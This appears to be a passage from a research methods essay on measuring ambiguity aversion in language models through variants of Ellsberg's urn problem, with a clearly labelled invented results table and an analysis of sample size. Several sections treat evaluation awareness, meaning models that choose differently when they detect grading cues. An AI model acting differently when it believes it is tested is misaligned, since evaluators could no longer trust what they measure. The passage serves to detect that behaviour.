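| New story, original, graded | Known | Unknown | Known | Known | Free choice of outcome, stated probabilities |
| New story, original, ordinary use | Known | Unknown | Known | Unknown | Free choice of outcome, stated probabilities |
| New story, altered, graded | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None: this cell checks understanding |
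| New story, altered, ordinary use | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None: this cell checks understanding |

Ambiguity aversion and suspicion make the same prediction in all eight cells, so this design can't separate them without another measure. The best one is probably to let the model choose the winning colour and then pick an urn. The suspicious model then has no offer to distrust, so it should choose Urn B, while the ambiguity-averse model should still choose Urn A. The ambiguity-averse model could escape the ambiguity by picking a colour at random, but Baillon and colleagues found no sign that people do this.

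Researchers could also ask for the probability of each outcome in a separate copy of the conversation. The suspicious model should answer below 50% for whichever outcome is on offer, while the ambiguity-averse model might say 50% or decline to give a single number.

The completion test and the familiarity question check for textbook recognition. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) used a completion test in a study of test awareness. All the models scored between 0.114 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they probably hadn't memorised the test items. If a model chooses a depot and then names Ellsberg in answer to the familiarity question, the new story hasn't disguised the problem for that model.

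The test-awareness column assumes that the model expects to be graded on prudence. If it expected to be graded on rationality and normally avoided unknown odds, the grading note would *lower* its rate of known choices. Asking in another copy which answer a grader would prefer could help explain the direction of any cue effect.

### An example with invented results

Suppose a model chooses the known option for both outcomes at these rates, all of which are invented:

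| Story and odds | Graded | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Urns, original odds | 90% | 80% |
| New stories, original odds | 60% | 40% |
| Urns, altered odds | 30% | 30% |
| New stories, altered odds | 0% | 0% |

At the original odds, replacing the new stories with urns raises the rate by 30 percentage points in the graded version and 40 in the ordinary one, so the average story effect is 35 points. The grading note raises the rate by 10 points with urns and 20 with new stories, so the average cue effect is 15 points. The interaction is the difference between those two cue effects, 10 − 20 = −10 points, which means the note raises the rate less with the famous urn story.

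No single explanation fits these rates, but a mixture comes close to fitting them. Suppose 40% of runs follow ambiguity aversion or suspicion, 30% follow textbook recognition, 20% follow test awareness, and 10% follow an even prior. With these shares, the predictions table gives the right rate in seven of the eight cells. For example, the AI should choose the known option in 40% + 30% + 20% = 90% of graded runs with urns and the original odds.

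The exception is the ordinary version of the same problem, where the mixture predicts 70% instead of 80%. Perhaps the urns revealed that it was a test in half of the test-aware runs, even without the grading note. A simple mixture of separate explanations produces no interaction in percentage points, so a clear interaction would suggest that one factor changes the effect of another.

But this interaction depends on the scale. The grading note raises the odds of choosing the known option from 4:1 to 9:1 with urns and from 2:3 to 3:2 with new stories. Both are increases by a factor of 2.25, so there is no interaction on the odds scale. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. If the urn rate is already close to 100%, as in the experiments by Tak and colleagues, they should also raise the prize for the unknown option until the rate is low enough to move in either direction.

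The altered odds help check the story effect. In this example, the model chooses the inferior known urn in 30% of runs, the same as the share for textbook recognition. If that rate had been zero, the model might have been repeating the famous answer only when the odds were also familiar, or the new stories might have made the unknown option attractive for some other reason.

Suspicion and ambiguity aversion could both contribute to the 40% rate of choosing the known option in new stories with the ordinary-use note. If the rate fell to 30% when the model could choose its own outcome, suspicion would be a reasonable explanation for the 10-point drop. The remaining 30 points would look more like ambiguity aversion, although the note may not have removed all test awareness.

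An average of 40% can also come from very different results. The model might choose the known option in 40% of runs of every story, or in every run of eight stories and no runs of the other twelve. The second result would suggest that something about the stories matters more than the missing odds, so researchers should report the rate for each story.

### Why 100 runs are not 100 participants

One hundred runs all come from the same model reading the same words, so they don't differ in history the way 100 people do. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) compares a model answering many prompts in one session to one person reading 40 sentences, who provides 40 observations but is still one participant.

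To learn how the model treats unknown odds in general, researchers need a sample of stories. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give the variance of an average over *N* items with *R* runs each as

(*B* + *W*/*R*)/*N*,

where *B* is the variance between the items' true rates and *W* is the average variance of a single run within an item. More runs reduce only the part that contains *W*, while more stories reduce both parts.

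Suppose the model chooses the known option 40% of the time on average, and its true rate varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then *B* is 0.2² = 0.04 and *W* is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.20.

| Stories | Runs of each story | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20.5 points |
| 10 | 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 5 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4.9 points |
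| 10 | Unlimited | 6.3 points |

The first four designs all use 100 runs. Treating those runs as independent participants would give an uncertainty of 4.9 points for each design, which is correct only when the runs use 100 different stories. With one story, the true uncertainty is about four times as large. Twenty stories with five runs each give the same precision as ten stories with unlimited runs.

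Real models may gain even less from repetition. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Programming problems aren't gambles, but models have been at least as consistent on the urn problem. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that running every exam question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spreading the same number of calls over more questions and wordings.

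If a cell has only one story, researchers can't estimate how much results vary between stories. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks with one source per group. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), removing the randomness from a model's answers triples the variance between questions, because each question's rate becomes either 0 or 1.

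Using every new story with both notes makes the cue effect easier to measure, because much of the variation between stories cancels out. Suppose there are 20 new stories with ten runs per note, and the cue effect has a standard deviation of 10 points between stories. Comparing each story with itself across the two notes gives a standard error of 5 points, while using a different 20 stories for each note gives 7.7. The invented cue effect of 20 points would be clear, but the interaction of −10 would be hard to distinguish from zero. Kaplan notes that halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many questions.

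These standard errors are only approximate for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against the usual confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and this experiment has only 20 stories. Researchers can write many versions of Ellsberg's urn problem but can't invent other famous problems, so the story effect compares one famous problem with a range of new stories. It also describes only the models in the experiment, and Lin advises against generalising from fewer than about five models.

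### What the design can't remove

The ordinary-use note reduces the test cues but can't eliminate them, and an unusual assurance that the situation is real might increase suspicion. A third version with no note would show whether each note changes the model's choices.

Asking a model whether it suspects a test can create the suspicion, even if the question comes after the choice. Kaplan avoided this by having two other models rate how much each question looked like a test. Behaviour changed no more on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. In the crossed design, such ratings could help show whether models choose the known option more often in stories that look more artificial. But the model making the choice might notice different things from the models rating the stories.

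A model that consistently prefers known odds in new stories could still have learned that preference from human text, since the models tested by Yechiam and Tarabeih copied people's reported preferences even between invented currencies. The crossed design can show that a choice doesn't depend on urns, but it can't show that the model would have made the same choice without human examples.

If researchers published the stories, later models could train on them and on the results. Researchers could instead publish the method and a few examples, keep most of the stories private, and write new ones for each generation of models. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the private set to prove later that they hadn't changed it. Stories sent to a company's model are no longer completely private, so a set for testing open models should stay on the researchers' own computers.

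New stories might differ from the old ones in ways unrelated to training data. To check, researchers could run both sets on an older open model whose weights haven't changed. If that model chooses the known option equally often in both sets but a newer one chooses it more often in the old set, the newer model may have learned from the old stories or from discussion of them.
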